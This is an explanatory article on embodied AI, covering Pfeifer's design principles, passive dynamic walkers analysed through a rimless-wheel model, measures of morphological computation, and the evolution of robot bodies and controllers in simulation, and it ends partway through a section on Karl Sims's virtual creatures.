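# Embodiment as a route to safe and capable machines: Pfeifer's programme and the co-design of bodies and controllers in simulation

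## Where the idea comes from and the terms it uses

Embodied artificial intelligence is an approach to AI and robotics based on the view that intelligent behaviour depends on an agent's body as well as on its brain or program. In this literature, an agent is any animal, person or robot that senses its surroundings and acts on them. Embodiment means that an agent's behaviour and learning depend on its body and on how that body interacts with the world. The Swiss computer scientist Rolf Pfeifer, who directed the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at the University of Zurich, worked out much of the theory from the 1990s onwards. His former doctoral student Josh Bongard, now at the University of Vermont, does related research in which computers design simulated bodies together with the programs that move them. Bongard has also made a claim about safety that is less clear than it first appears.

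### Intelligence as symbol manipulation

The field of AI dates from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, and for about three decades most of its researchers treated thinking as the manipulation of symbols by rules. They assumed that only the program mattered, so the same thought could in principle run on a brain or on a computer. Pfeifer and Bongard's *How the Body Shapes the Way We Think*, a 2007 book for general readers, describes the work that followed from this assumption: programs that played chess, proved theorems, or used long lists of if-then rules to imitate specialists such as doctors (the "expert systems" of the 1980s).

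Chess programs eventually beat almost every human player, but machines still could not walk over rough ground, handle a piece of string or make sense of an everyday scene. Most companies that had started building expert systems went bankrupt in the late 1980s. The best-known robot of the era was Shakey, at the Stanford Research Institute. Its builders concentrated on its internal computations, and it could operate only in simple, unchanging surroundings that they had designed for it.

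In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, traced the trouble to the starting assumption, the "symbol system hypothesis". On this hypothesis, a central reasoner works on symbols supplied by perception and need not know what they mean. Brooks asked how perception was supposed to arrive at the right symbols. In a standard puzzle of the time, a monkey has to get at some bananas, and the program is given only boxes, bananas and facts about what is above what. This description is enough for working out how to reach the bananas, but not for deciding whether they are rotten. The right description depends on the task, and Brooks complained that the hypothesis had led vision researchers to seek a general-purpose system that would describe everything at once.

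His alternative was the "physical grounding hypothesis", which holds that an intelligent system needs representations connected to the physical world through sensors and motors, and that typed input and output are not enough. He reported that once he and his colleagues committed to this idea, they soon had no need for traditional symbolic representations. He argued that "the world is its own best model" because it is always up to date and leaves nothing out, and that a robot only has to sense it in the right way and often enough.

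Brooks's first robot of this kind, Allen, had a control program with three layers, each of which ran from sensing to movement. The lowest layer treated every sonar echo as a force pushing the robot away, stronger the closer the obstacle, so Allen sat in the middle of a room until somebody approached and then scurried off. The second made Allen head in a random direction about every ten seconds. The third looked for distant places and steered towards them while the avoidance layer kept running. The program contained no map of the room. Two later robots, the toy cars Tom and Jerry, ran a similar three-layer program on a single chip with 256 logic gates.

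Brooks also argued from evolution. Single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and insects about 450 million years ago, whereas writing is less than 5,000 years old. Since the ability to move about and react to a changing world took nearly all of that time to evolve, he reasoned, it was probably the hard part, and reasoning and language are fairly simple once it is in place. He acknowledged that the same dates could also suggest that symbols were the key invention, after which everything sped up, and that engineers can skip the rest. He replied that mobile robots built on symbols performed worse than physically grounded ones, but granted that neither approach seemed close to human-level general intelligence.

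Brooks has pointed out that Alan Turing had already considered an embodied machine a "sure" route to a thinking one, but set it aside because the technology of his day made it impractical.

### Pfeifer's programme in Zurich

Brooks's objection was mainly about how perception should connect to action. The body of his robot Allen was a platform for sonar and wheels, and its shape mattered little to his argument. Pfeifer's laboratory gave the body a larger role. Pfeifer and Bongard recall that many researchers took up robots after Brooks and were still disappointed. They suspect this was because people kept their old habit of programming robots directly for each task, which took heavy computation and produced movement too slow for tasks such as running. Besides putting a program into a machine, researchers had to ask which parts of the task its limbs and materials could take over.

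The Zurich group pursued this by building machines that do what an animal does, in order to find out how the animal does it. It called this the synthetic methodology, or "understanding by building". Members of the laboratory worked with the ant researcher Rüdiger Wehner to build the Sahabots, a series of robots that imitated the navigation of a desert ant living on a Tunisian salt pan. They wanted to show that the mechanisms biologists had proposed could in principle produce the ant's behaviour. Pfeifer and Bongard note that success would not prove that the ant uses these mechanisms.

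Pfeifer also wanted general rules for designing intelligent agents. He published a first set of design principles in 1996, as Pfeifer and Gomez recount, and a fuller set followed in a textbook, Pfeifer and Scheier's *Understanding Intelligence* (1999). The book starts from the idea that brains evolved to control behaviour and keep their owners alive, and that the ability to do mathematical proofs was an extra. *New Robotics* (Pfeifer, Iida and Bongard, 2005) contrasts the principles with traditional robotics, which had established methods such as control theory but did not take its ideas from biology.

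Pfeifer says that when he argued at AI conferences in the early 1990s that intelligence requires embodiment, he met mostly negative reactions and no real discussion, and that he and many colleagues moved to conferences on adaptive behaviour and artificial life. By 2017, neural networks trained on huge amounts of data had made progress in image recognition and speech, where the older symbolic programs had struggled, and had beaten a champion at the board game Go. Pfeifer (2017), in *How the Body Shapes the Way We Think*, a lecture given ten years after the book of that name, listed these achievements but objected that the field still equated intelligence with software and ignored shape, materials and the environment.

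### A four-legged robot and the terms it needs

Suppose a team wants a four-legged robot to cross a field. Its morphology is its body: the length and stiffness of the legs, the way the joints bend, and the placement of motors and sensors. Sensor placement is included because it determines which signals reach the controller. The controller is a program that, many times a second, takes in readings such as joint angles, tilt and the pressure under each foot, and sends commands to the motors. Today it is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Changing these numbers changes how the robot moves.

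Testing thousands of controllers on hardware is slow and wears out the robot's legs, so much of the work starts in simulation. A physics engine stores the position, speed and mass of each part of the robot. At each small time step, it adds up the forces from gravity, friction, the motors and the ground, then calculates where each part goes next. Pfeifer and Bongard warn that it is easy to cheat in simulation. A real walking robot has to deal with bumps in the field, but a simulated one meets them only if somebody programs them in. The difference between a design's performance in simulation and its performance when built is called the "reality gap".

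Reinforcement learning finds the controller's numbers by trial and error. (Its practitioners call the controller a policy.) The team chooses a reward, perhaps a point for every metre forward and a penalty for falling over. The numbers start out random, so the robot twitches and collapses. The algorithm runs many trials, compares those with higher and lower rewards, and adjusts the numbers to make the motor commands from the better trials more likely. After enough rounds the robot walks, although nobody has specified the movements.

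R(m, c) is the average reward that a robot with morphology m and controller c collects in a trial. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps m fixed and searches for the c that maximizes R(m, c). This matches normal engineering practice. Scientific American's *Evolution Gym Sculpts Novel Robot Bodies and Brains* explains that roboticists usually design a body first and then train an AI to control it.

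Evolutionary search can change the body too, by applying variation, scoring and selection to a population of designs. The computer makes copies of the four-legged robot with small random changes, so that one has longer shins and another has a fifth leg. It tests each copy in the simulator and gives it a score, called its fitness. Then it discards the poor designs and copies the good ones with fresh changes. Bongard told Communications of the ACM that many designs in such a search fail to move or only jiggle about, while a few move a small distance forward and become the parents of the next batch. In *Evolutionary Robotics*, a review of the field, Bongard (2013) compared the method to the way farmers breed crops for yield, except that engineers then manufacture the best simulated robots.

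Co-design means searching over the body m and the controller c together. This is difficult because a body cannot be scored on its own. If the computer lengthens the robot's shins but keeps the old controller, the robot will probably fall, and the team will learn very little about long shins. One remedy is to train a new controller for each new body and score the body by the best reward that controller reaches. Researchers at Stanford University did roughly this in 2021 with unimals, simulated animals made of a head and jointed limbs. Evolution altered the bodies, and reinforcement learning trained each one from scratch.

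These bodies exist only in software. Pfeifer and Bongard reserve the word "embodied" for real physical systems, though they allow engineers to test designs in a physically realistic simulation. Researchers who work with virtual creatures also use the word for any agent whose body obeys simulated physics.

### What "smart and safe" claims

MIT Technology Review covered the Stanford experiment on 19 October 2021 and quoted Bongard. The Robophilosophy blog post *Unimals are Among Us* reproduces his comment: "Embodiment is our only hope of making machines that are both smart and safe." That sentence combines at least five claims, and someone could accept any one of them while doubting the rest.

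- A good body makes control easier. If the four-legged robot has springy legs, the springs absorb the shock of each landing and the controller need not calculate a response to it. Pfeifer and Bongard make the same point about the human ankle.
- Body and controller are best designed together. A team that settles the legs first may leave the controller with a problem it cannot solve well. In a recent project on robot co-design, Ha, Liu and Song, in *Transformer Transformer*, put it this way: a bad embodiment can hamper even a great policy.
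- A good body helps an agent generalise, that is, cope with tasks or surroundings that its training left out. Of two robots that learned to walk on flat ground, the one with the better body should manage a slope better, or learn to manage it sooner. According to Stanford HAI's *How Bodies Get Smarts*, the university's own account of the unimal study, body shape did affect how well the creatures learned new tasks.
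- Intelligence needs a body. Here the comparison is with having no body at all, so a walking robot is no longer the obvious test case. Pfeifer and Bongard say that theories of intelligence as computation are "doomed to failure". Part of their position is a definition, however, since they state that they ascribe intelligence only to physical agents.
- A body makes an agent safe.

Bongard calls embodiment the only hope, which is a stronger claim than saying that it helps to make machines smart or safe. His claim means that every other route to machines with both qualities fails, including routes through software that controls no motors.

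"Safe" can also mean two things. Physical safety means that contact with a machine, or its mechanical failure, is unlikely to injure anyone. It depends on factors such as weight, speed, sharp edges and how far a limb gives when it hits a person. Pfeifer meant physical safety when he listed safe interaction among the benefits of building robots from soft materials in his 2017 lecture. Behavioural safety is the agent's tendency to choose actions that do not harm people, in familiar and unfamiliar situations, and it depends on what the controller has learned to do.

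A robot can be safe in one of these senses and not the other. A small, foam-covered version of the four-legged machine can hardly bruise a child, but it may still carry a lit candle into a room full of curtains if it is rewarded only for distance travelled. A heavy steel version might have a controller that reliably keeps it away from people and still break somebody's foot when a hip joint fails. Bongard's own explanation, in Farsight's *Embodying Artificial Intelligence*, concerns behaviour, since he considers a machine dangerous if it does not realise that it may itself be at risk.

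## How a body can do part of the controller's work

Some two-legged machines can walk down a gentle slope with no motors, sensors or controller. Gravity and the shape and weight of their legs produce the steps. Pfeifer and his colleagues often used these machines to show how a body can take over part of a controller's job. The physics is simple enough to work through by hand, and the same calculation shows the limits of what the body can contribute.

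### A walking machine without motors

In the 1980s, most walking robots used a controller to produce each step. Some continually corrected their joint angles toward a target, while others played back motor forces that engineers had calculated in advance. Tad McGeer, an engineer at Simon Fraser University in Canada, started instead from a toy that waddles down a ramp by itself, rocking sideways to lift each foot. In *Passive Dynamic Walking* (1990), he compared his approach to the Wright brothers', who studied gliders first and then found that adding an engine was only a small change.

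His test machine had stiff legs with semicircular feet and a hinge at the hip. He started it by hand at the top of a ramp, and after a few steps it settled into a steady gait. On a 2.5 per cent slope, it walked at 0.46 metres per second with a stride angle typical of humans.

McGeer explained why the gait was steady by imagining a wagon wheel with no rim, rolling on the ends of its spokes. Each spoke in turn acts as the standing leg. Tedrake's MIT course notes, *Underactuated Robotics* (2024), describe a version in which the spokes weigh nothing and all the mass is at the hub.

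Suppose the wheel has eight spokes of length l. Neighbouring spokes are 45 degrees apart, so half the angle between them, a, is 22.5 degrees. The ground slopes down at an angle s, and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s². Let u be the square of the wheel's angular speed just after a spoke hits the ground.

Each step has two parts. First, the hub swings over the standing spoke like an upside-down pendulum and comes down on the other side. Over the whole step it drops by a height of 2l sin(s) sin(a), and gravity turns that height into speed, which adds (4g/l) sin(s) sin(a) to u. Then the next spoke hits the ground. The hub has been moving at right angles to the old spoke, but the new spoke forces it to move at right angles to itself, and the two directions differ by 2a. The part of the motion that points along the new spoke disappears in the impact. This multiplies the speed by cos(2a),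 and therefore u by cos²(2a). Putting the two parts together gives

u(next) = cos²(2a) × [u + (4g/l) sin(s) sin(a)]

For eight spokes, cos²(2a) is one half. With spokes one metre long and a slope of 0.08 radians (about 4.6 degrees), gravity adds about 1.20 rad²/s² to u per step, so u(next) = (u + 1.20)/2. If u starts at 1.20, it rises to 2.40 during the step, and the impact halves it to 1.20 again. In general, the steady value of u is (4g/l) sin(s) sin(a) cot²(2a).

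If somebody pushes the wheel up to 2.00, the next values are 1.60, 1.40, 1.30 and 1.25, so the error halves at every step. The wheel has no sensor to detect excess speed. It slows down because gravity adds a fixed amount at each step while the impact removes a fixed share, so a wheel going too fast loses more than it gains.

### Where the wheel stops

The hub must also have enough speed to get over the top of the standing spoke, which requires u to be greater than (2g/l)[1 − cos(a − s)], or about 0.95 on the same slope. A wheel that starts at u = 1.00 speeds up, with u rising to 1.10 and then 1.15. One that starts at u = 0.90 tips back, rocks between two spokes and comes to rest on both.

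On flat ground gravity adds nothing, so u halves at each impact, and it must be about 1.49 for the hub to get over. If u starts at 10, it falls to 5, then 2.5, then 1.25, which is too low, and the wheel stops. A harder push only delays this. The same formulas give about 0.068 radians, or 3.9 degrees, as the shallowest slope on which this wheel can keep rolling, so the slope in the example is not far above the minimum.

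A steeper slope gives a larger margin. At 0.15 radians, the steady value is about 2.24, and the wheel needs only 0.57 to keep going. But it also rolls faster, and the only way to choose a different speed is to change the slope or build a different wheel.

Doubling the number of spokes to 16 shows another compromise, because the impacts that waste energy also correct the speed. The impacts become gentler, so the steady value on the original slope rises from 1.20 to about 3.56. But each impact leaves 85 per cent of an error in place, compared with 50 per cent for the eight-spoke wheel.

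### From the wheel to legs

McGeer derived his walker from a wheel by keeping two spokes, joining them with a hinge and giving each a curved foot, like a piece of the rim. One leg rolls over its foot while the other swings forward as a pendulum. If the swinging leg lands at the right moment, it continues the rolling motion. McGeer calculated that, for his test machine on the 2.5 per cent slope, each step would reduce an error in speed to about 70 per cent of its previous size.

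McGeer's machine stepped more slowly than his calculations first predicted. He suspected friction in the rubber soles and added a term for it, which brought the predictions close to what the machine did, though he had no independent way to measure the friction. With that term, the calculations predicted that walking would be unstable on slopes below 0.8 per cent.

Human walking is only partly like this. Tedrake describes recordings in which the muscles of the swinging leg were quiet except at the start and end of the swing, which suggests that the leg mostly swings by itself. But when McGeer timed his own leg swinging freely from a ledge, he found that his walking steps took only 0.36 to 0.39 of its full pendulum period, compared with 0.65 for the idealised two-legged wheel, so he was evidently using his muscles to speed up the swing.

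Later walkers added the engine McGeer had in mind. Denise, which Martijn Wisse built at Delft University, walks on flat ground with a single reflex. When a sensor detects that one foot has touched down, air-powered actuators move the other leg forward. In a 2012 lecture, *Morphology, morphosis and materials*, Pfeifer also described the Cornell Ranger, a walker from Andy Ruina's group at Cornell University that covered 65 kilometres on one battery charge.

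*Design Principles for Neurorobotics* (Krichmar and Hwu, 2022) lists the energy that walking takes per unit of weight and distance as 3.23 for Honda's humanoid robot Asimo and 0.20 for both a Cornell biped and a human being. Asimo uses about sixteen times as much as the Cornell biped by this measure, but the two robots do different jobs. Pfeifer and colleagues note that the Honda robot can climb stairs, push a cart and open a door.

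### Pfeifer's design principles

The 2005 paper by Pfeifer and colleagues uses the passive walker to illustrate two of its thirteen design principles. One is cheap design, in the sense of simple design, which means that a robot should exploit physics and the surroundings it works in. Wheels are a cheap design for an office because office floors are flat. The passive walker uses its ramp as a source of energy.

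Under the principle of ecological balance, an agent's sensors, motors and controller should match one another in complexity, and the work should be divided sensibly between its shape, its materials and its controller. Fumiya Iida's four-legged robot Puppy is an example of this division. Feedback control is often too slow for running, so Iida gave Puppy springy legs and a flexible spine and had the controller swing four motors back and forth in a fixed rhythm. Puppy has no sensors to measure its tilt or detect whether a foot is on the ground. It still runs stably, with moments when all four feet are in the air, at 20 to 50 centimetres per second depending on the delay between the front and back legs. However, it needs feet that slide easily over the floor.

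Stumpy, another Zurich robot, consists of an upright T on top of an upside-down T, with wide springy feet and two motorised joints. It has no proper legs, but it can walk, hop, move sideways and turn on the spot by swinging its weighted upper beam.

The placement of sensors can also simplify the controller's job. When a housefly flies straight ahead, objects to the side sweep across its eye faster than objects in front. The facets of the eye are packed more densely towards the front, which compensates for the difference, so the fly can use the same motion-detecting circuit across the whole eye. Nicolas Franceschini and colleagues built a robot that uses the same arrangement to avoid obstacles.

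Under the principle of sensory-motor coordination, an agent's own actions should help produce the signals it needs. Picking up a cup, for instance, brings it into view while the fingertips feel it, so visual and tactile signals arrive together. Krichmar and Hwu give a robot example from Fitzpatrick and Metta. A camera has trouble separating a toy block from a table of the same colour, so the robot moved its hand until it happened to hit the block. The block moved while the table stayed still, which let the robot tell them apart.

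The other five principles for designing an agent are less closely tied to particular robots:

- Three constituents: engineers should design the robot, its task and its environment together. The passive walker makes little sense without its ramp.
- Complete agent: the robot should sense for itself, act without constant help and be able to keep going for long periods in the physical world.
- Parallel, loosely coupled processes: many processes should run side by side, without a central program that waits for each to finish. When a walking insect lifts one leg, the load on the others changes at once, and this helps to coordinate them.
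- Redundancy: different parts should overlap in what they can do. A robot with a camera and a sense of touch can still work in the dark, while a robot with ten cameras cannot.
- Value: something in the robot has to mark results as good or bad, so that it repeats the actions that led to good ones.

The value principle matters most for behavioural safety because it concerns what an agent will try to do, but it is also one of the least developed. Pfeifer and colleagues say nobody had found a generally accepted solution, and they do not discuss it further.

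The remaining five principles are about method. Besides understanding by building, they include emergence, which means letting behaviour arise from the robot's interaction with its surroundings instead of programming it in detail. Pfeifer's lecture illustrates this with small Lego machines that were all controlled in the same way, by turning their wheels constantly. One of them, Crazy Bird, turned around its own axis because its loosely hanging feet were made of materials with different friction. It also illustrates the frame-of-reference principle, that complicated behaviour need not have a complicated cause. The diversity-compliance principle is that a robot should behave in varied ways within the limits that physics sets, as Stumpy does with two joints. The time-perspectives principle is that explanations should cover three time scales, namely the present moment, the agent's lifetime and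 its evolution.

The principles are vague as guidance for an engineer. According to them, there is a good division of work between springs and software, but they include no method for calculating it for a given robot. Pfeifer and colleagues admit that their examples are mostly qualitative, and they thought the principles would be more convincing if artificial evolution arrived at them without having them built in.

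### Turning a collision into a climb

Besides keeping a regular movement going, as in these examples, a body can carry out a single manoeuvre for which a nervous system may be too slow. Jayaram, Mongeau and colleagues (2018), in *Transition by head-on collision*, filmed American cockroaches running at a wall at about one metre per second. The film, shot at 500 frames per second, showed most of them crashing into the wall head first, though to the naked eye they moved smoothly from floor to wall. The impact tipped the body upwards, and the legs then gripped the wall. The whole transition took about 75 milliseconds.

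In 86 of 107 runs, the cockroach hit the wall head-first. In the rest, it raised its body beforehand and braked with its legs. The insects that crashed had been running faster, but the two methods took about the same time, so not slowing down did not delay them. The count includes only runs that ended with the cockroach on the wall, so it does not show how often crashing works.

There is good evidence that the body is responsible. The antennae touched the wall only about 20 milliseconds before the head did, too late for the known escape responses to antennal touch, which take 35 to 40 milliseconds. The shell also absorbed about 95 per cent of the impact's energy. To check that this did not depend on muscles, the team hung freshly dead cockroaches on a wire and swung them into a block of brass, and the rebound was similar.

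The team then put a sloping cardboard nose on DASH, a six-legged robot that weighs 16 grams and carries no sensors. The robot ran into a wall at 80 centimetres per second and pitched upwards without damage. It did not climb the wall, because its feet had nothing to grip with.

The method does not scale up well. Larger animals carry more energy per kilogram when they run, and their bodies can absorb less of it per kilogram. Jayaram and colleagues estimate that above a body mass of about one kilogram, an animal running at full speed carries more energy than its body can absorb, so a crash is likely to do lasting damage. The estimate is rough because it treats animals as cubes with the density of water.

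A large robot can still use its body in place of a fast reaction. Krichmar and Hwu describe a robot football player built on a two-wheeled Segway. Its camera was so slow that the ball bounced off before the robot could respond. After much trial and error, its builders fastened a hoop of soft plastic tubing around the robot at the right height. The hoop trapped the ball long enough for the sensors to find it.

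### Measuring the body's share

These examples suggest that the body contributes to behaviour, but they don't measure how much. In *Quantifying Morphological Computation*, Zahedi and Ay (2013) looked for a measure in information theory, the mathematics of how much one thing reveals about another. They started from two ideas, the world's contribution to an agent's behaviour and the contribution of the agent's own actions.

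To express the first idea, let w be the state of the world now, a the command that the controller sends, and w′ the state of the world a moment later. "World" here means everything outside the controller, including the body. The contribution of the world is then

MC = Σ p(w, a, w′) log₂ [ p(w′ | w, a) / p(w′ | a) ]

The denominator is the probability of the next state given only the command, and the numerator is its probability given the present state as well. The logarithm measures, in bits, how much knowing the present state improves the prediction. The sum averages this improvement over all combinations of present state, command and next state, weighted by how often each occurs.

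Suppose a leg is forward half the time and back the other half. If a stiff motor puts the leg wherever the controller commands, its present position adds nothing to the prediction of its next one, and MC is 0. If the leg instead swings back and forth like a pendulum regardless of the command, its present position is enough to predict the next one and the command doesn't help. The fraction is then 1 divided by 1/2, and MC is 1 bit.

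This example also shows the formula's main omission, which is whether the behaviour is useful. A pendulum leg that carries a walker across a room scores 1 bit, and so does a broken leg that swings in the same rhythm. The formula also does not separate the body from the ground it walks on.

Another difficulty arises when body and command act jointly. Suppose the leg changes position when the command is "move" and stays put when the command is "stay", with both commands equally common. The command and the present position together predict the next position perfectly, but neither predicts anything about it alone. Under the formula, the whole bit counts as the world's contribution. A follow-up, *Quantifying Morphological Computation based on an Information Decomposition of the Sensorimotor Loop* (2015), reports that the two original ideas gave different results and proposes counting only "unique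 information", which in this setting is what the present state reveals and the command does not. By this measure, the leg in the example scores 0.

These measures are meant for agents with a controller, so they don't cover the passive walker. Zahedi and Ay accept that "morphological computation" may be an overstatement for a purely mechanical system, and they treat the walker as an allegory for human walking.

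*Exploring the effects of robotic design on learning and neural control* (2023) proposes a measure closer to an engineer's concerns, which is how much a design enlarges the set of controller settings that work best. For a fixed body m, this means counting the controllers c that achieve a high average reward R(m, c). The more such controllers there are, the easier it is to find one. A broken leg would get no credit because it doesn't enlarge this set.

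### Is the body computing?

Pfeifer and Bongard define morphological computation as processes the body performs that the brain would otherwise have to perform. In *What Is Morphological Computation?*, Müller and Hoffmann (2017) point out that this could mean either that a good body reduces the amount of computation a task requires, or that the amount stays the same and the body does some of it. They accept that bodies make control easier but think that talk of "offloading" computation to the body is misleading.

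A gecko's foot shows the problem with saying that a body takes over calculations from the brain. Geckos climb glass using van der Waals forces, weak attractions that act only between surfaces that are extremely close together. The foot divides into toes, ridges, hairs and still finer tips, which bring enough of it into contact with the glass for the gecko to hold on. A gecko with smooth, hard feet would slide off however much its brain computed, so the foot isn't replacing a calculation.

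Müller and Hoffmann sort the usual examples into three groups. In the first, the body makes control easier, as in the passive walker, the gecko's foot and a gripper made from a bag of ground coffee. In the second, it makes perception easier, as in the fly's eye. In the third, which has only a few cases, the body computes in the ordinary sense.

*The implications of embodiment for behavior and cognition* (2012), which Matej Hoffmann wrote with Pfeifer, uses the term "morphological computation" for cases where the body and its materials take over functions that people normally attribute to the brain. In *The body is not there to compute* (2025), Hoffmann says that the term was a metaphor and that nobody designed the passive walker to compute anything. He also recalls Pfeifer's story about the researcher Inman Harvey, who came up after a talk and said that he agreed with all of it, except that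 he would call it "morphological non-computation".

The term "morphological computation" remains in use. *System 0/1/2/3* (2025), a theory of cognition at several speeds, counts the walker as an example but describes such processes as occurring "without explicit computation", which comes close to conceding the objection.

*Intelligence as Computation* (2024) defends the opposite view. It argues that a computer chip also computes only because of how its parts are arranged, so if structured physics counts as computing in a chip, it should count in a leg. The premise is true, but the same argument applies to a stone rolling down a hill, which also has a structure and obeys physics. If the stone computes, then calling a leg a computer tells us nothing particular about legs. Hoffmann similarly says that the walker computes only if everything does.

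A better reply comes from physical reservoir computing, the case that Müller and Hoffmann accept. Training a neural network usually means adjusting all its connections. In reservoir computing, the engineers leave a large random network (the reservoir) alone and adjust only its outputs. A signal spreads through the network and echoes there for a while, so the state of the network at any moment mixes recent inputs in many complicated ways. A weighted sum is then often enough to get the desired result:

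y(t) = w₁x₁(t) + w₂x₂(t) + … + wₙxₙ(t)

Here each x is the state of one part of the reservoir at time t, y is the output, and training sets only the weights w.

Helmut Hauser, Pfeifer and colleagues used simulated masses joined by springs as the reservoir, in place of a neural network. These have the two properties the method needs: their response is not proportional to the push they receive, and they keep wobbling for a while afterwards, so their state depends on the recent past. With a few dozen masses and springs and trained feedback, the system could reproduce the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard equation for a self-sustaining rhythm. It could also generate motor signals for four different gaits of a four-legged robot. Hauser, Nakajima, Pfeifer and colleagues also applied the method to soft arms modelled on an octopus's, first in simulation and then with a silicone arm in a tank of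 water.

In these experiments the springs do the hard, nonlinear part of a calculation, and researchers can check the output against the right answer. Neither is true of the wheel on the slope. Hoffmann accepts the results but regards such bodies as demonstrations, not yet practical technology. So the reply shows that a body can compute, but most of Pfeifer's examples remain cases where the body only makes control easier. Those cases are enough to support the claim that a good body helps the controller.

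### What a specialised body gives up

The more a body does by itself, the more it ties the controller to one way of behaving. Pfeifer and colleagues call this the tradeoff of cheap design. The passive walker needs no control, but it stops working if the angle of its ramp changes too much. Puppy has a milder form of the problem. It can't speed up as smoothly as a wheeled robot because its controller has to work with the natural rhythm of its springs and spine.

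Ghazi-Zahedi, Rieffel and colleagues (2021) explain in *Recent Trends in Morphological Computation* that engineers build conventional robots with rigid parts and powerful motors to suppress any movement the controller did not command. A rigid body is easy to control because it fits a simple model, and on a factory floor such robots outperform animals at fast, precise work, but they use energy to override the body's natural movements.

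An animal's tendons and muscles absorb shocks and store energy, while its reflexes and brain deal with what these cannot handle. Krichmar and Hwu stress that passive dynamics are not enough for a full range of natural behaviour. In their view, passive dynamics help by leaving the nervous system more capacity for planning and correcting errors. They also point out that walking on four legs is more efficient than walking on two, but leaves no hands free.

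Spare joints and muscles also help. A person can reach for a cup with many combinations of shoulder, elbow and wrist movements. Hoffmann credits this surplus with much of animals' versatility. It looks wasteful to a designer who wants one efficient solution, but Hoffmann warns that a design method that removed it would leave bodies less able to cope with unexpected situations.

Another solution is a body that can change. Pfeifer's laboratory built an actuator with adjustable stiffness, so the same joint could be springy for one task and firm for another. In his lecture, Pfeifer suggests that cockroaches may do something similar when they climb over an obstacle. The brain would change the setting of a shoulder joint, and the local circuits that drive the legs would keep the same rhythm, which would now lift the body higher. He calls the idea "highly speculative".

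All of these remedies make design harder, because each adds choices about the body that interact with choices about the controller. Hoffmann and Müller observe in *Simple or complex bodies?* that engineers still fine-tune robot bodies largely without a general method, and that body optimisation lags behind controller development.

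## How bodies are encoded and evolved in simulation

A computer can take over some of this fine-tuning, but somebody first has to decide how to represent a body as data. This representation is called the encoding, and a mutation is a random change to it. The encoding limits which bodies a search can reach and makes some much easier to reach than others. Suppose the encoding of a four-legged robot has one number for the length of all its legs. A single mutation can then lengthen all four. If each leg has its own number, lengthening all four equally takes four matching mutations, but a single mutation can produce a robot with one long leg.

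### A search inside a search

As before, R(m, c) is the average reward that a robot with morphology m and controller c collects. Co-design looks for the body m* that satisfies

m* = argmax over m of R(m, c*(m)), where c*(m) = argmax over c of R(m, c)

"Argmax" means the choice that gives the highest value. The second expression picks the best controller for one particular body, and the first compares bodies by the reward each gets with its own best controller. The survey *Embodied Co-Design for Rapidly Evolving Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this as one optimisation nested inside another, and adds that the search takes a lot of computation because each new body typically needs its own training.

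Suppose a robot with short shins scores 5 with its best controller, and a copy with longer shins would score 8 with its own. The formula ranks the longer shins higher, but a training run may not find c*(m). If training stops when the long-shinned robot has reached only 4, the search rejects the better body.

Experiments with Evolution Gym, a set of test tasks from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), show how much computation a search for bodies can take. In *Evolution Gym*, Bhatia, Jackson and colleagues (2022) trained each body for 512,000 steps and tried up to 750 bodies per search, for a total of up to 384 million steps. The controller acts 50 times per simulated second, so each body trains for about 2.8 hours of simulated time and a full search covers about 89 days. A search usually took between several hours and twenty hours on a machine with 80 processors, and the team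 ran 180 searches (three methods on ten tasks, six times each).

Even so, 750 bodies are a tiny sample of the possible designs. Most of these robots fit in a five-by-five grid, and each cell can be empty or hold one of four materials. There are 5²⁵ ways to fill the grid, or about 300 quadrillion, though some are useless because the body is in separate pieces or has no muscles. No search can try more than a tiny fraction of them, so the result depends heavily on which bodies the encoding and its mutations make likely.

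### Sims's virtual creatures

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated animals made of rectangular blocks. He encoded each animal as a directed graph, a set of nodes joined by one-way links. Each node specifies a block's size, the type of joint that attaches it to the previous block, how far the joint bends and how many times the block may repeat. Each link gives the next block's position, angle and scale, and whether it is mirrored.

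To grow a body, the program starts at one node and follows the links. For example, a "segment" node might link to itself, with a limit of four repeats, and also link twice to a "leg" node, once in mirror image. These two nodes produce a centipede with four segments and eight legs.

Each node also contains part of the controller. This is a small circuit with sensors for joint angles, touch or light, units that perform operations such as adding, storing values or producing a wave, and outputs that drive the joint. When the program copies a leg, it copies the circuit too, so the new leg has its own local control. Neighbouring parts can exchange signals, and a separate group of units can coordinate the whole body.

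Mutation can slightly change any number in the graph or redirect, add or remove links. It can also add a new node, which the program deletes if nothing connects to it. Some offspring have two parents. For these, the program either splices the parents' lists of nodes together or attaches part of one parent's graph to the other's.

This encoding makes repetition and symmetry easy to produce. One mutation to the leg node changes all eight of the centipede's legs, and one change to the repeat limit adds a segment with a pair of legs. A centipede with a single claw among its legs is much less likely, because the claw needs its own node and a link that applies in only one place. Soft or curved bodies are impossible, since every part is a rigid block.

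Sims avoided the nested problem by testing each creature with the circuit it had inherited, without any training, usually for about ten seconds of simulated time. From a typical population of 300, he kept the best fifth and replaced the rest with offspring of the survivors, so a run of 100 generations tried about 24,000 creatures. Together they had at most 67 hours of simulated time, less than the combined practice time of two dozen Evolution Gym bodies. The drawback is that a promising body with an unsuitable circuit gets a low score and dies out.

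A run of Sims's system took around three hours on a parallel computer with 32 processors. According to *Aesthetically Evolved Virtual Pets*, which describes a later system of the same kind, the physics simulation used more than 95 per cent of the computing time. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies* reviews later work by several researchers who replicated Sims's results on standard PCs and in some cases extended them.

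### Swimming, walking and fighting over a box

For swimming, Sims turned gravity off, added drag and scored the creatures by speed. He gave more weight to the last part of the test so that a single push at the start was not enough. Many runs produced simple paddlers and tail-waggers. Others produced creatures with two symmetrical flippers, or long "watersnakes" that wound through the water.

When Sims evolved creatures for walking, he let each one collapse with its muscles off and started the test once it had settled, because a tall creature can cover some distance by falling over. Some of the resulting creatures walked or hopped on leg-like parts. Others shuffled along like inchworms, or rocked themselves forward by wagging a limb in the air. Sims warned that evolving creatures would inevitably exploit any bug in the simulated physics that gave them free energy.

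He also made creatures compete in pairs for a cube placed between them. If d₁ and d₂ are the distances from the two creatures to the cube after eight seconds, the first creature's score is

f₁ = 1 + (d₂ − d₁)/(d₁ + d₂)

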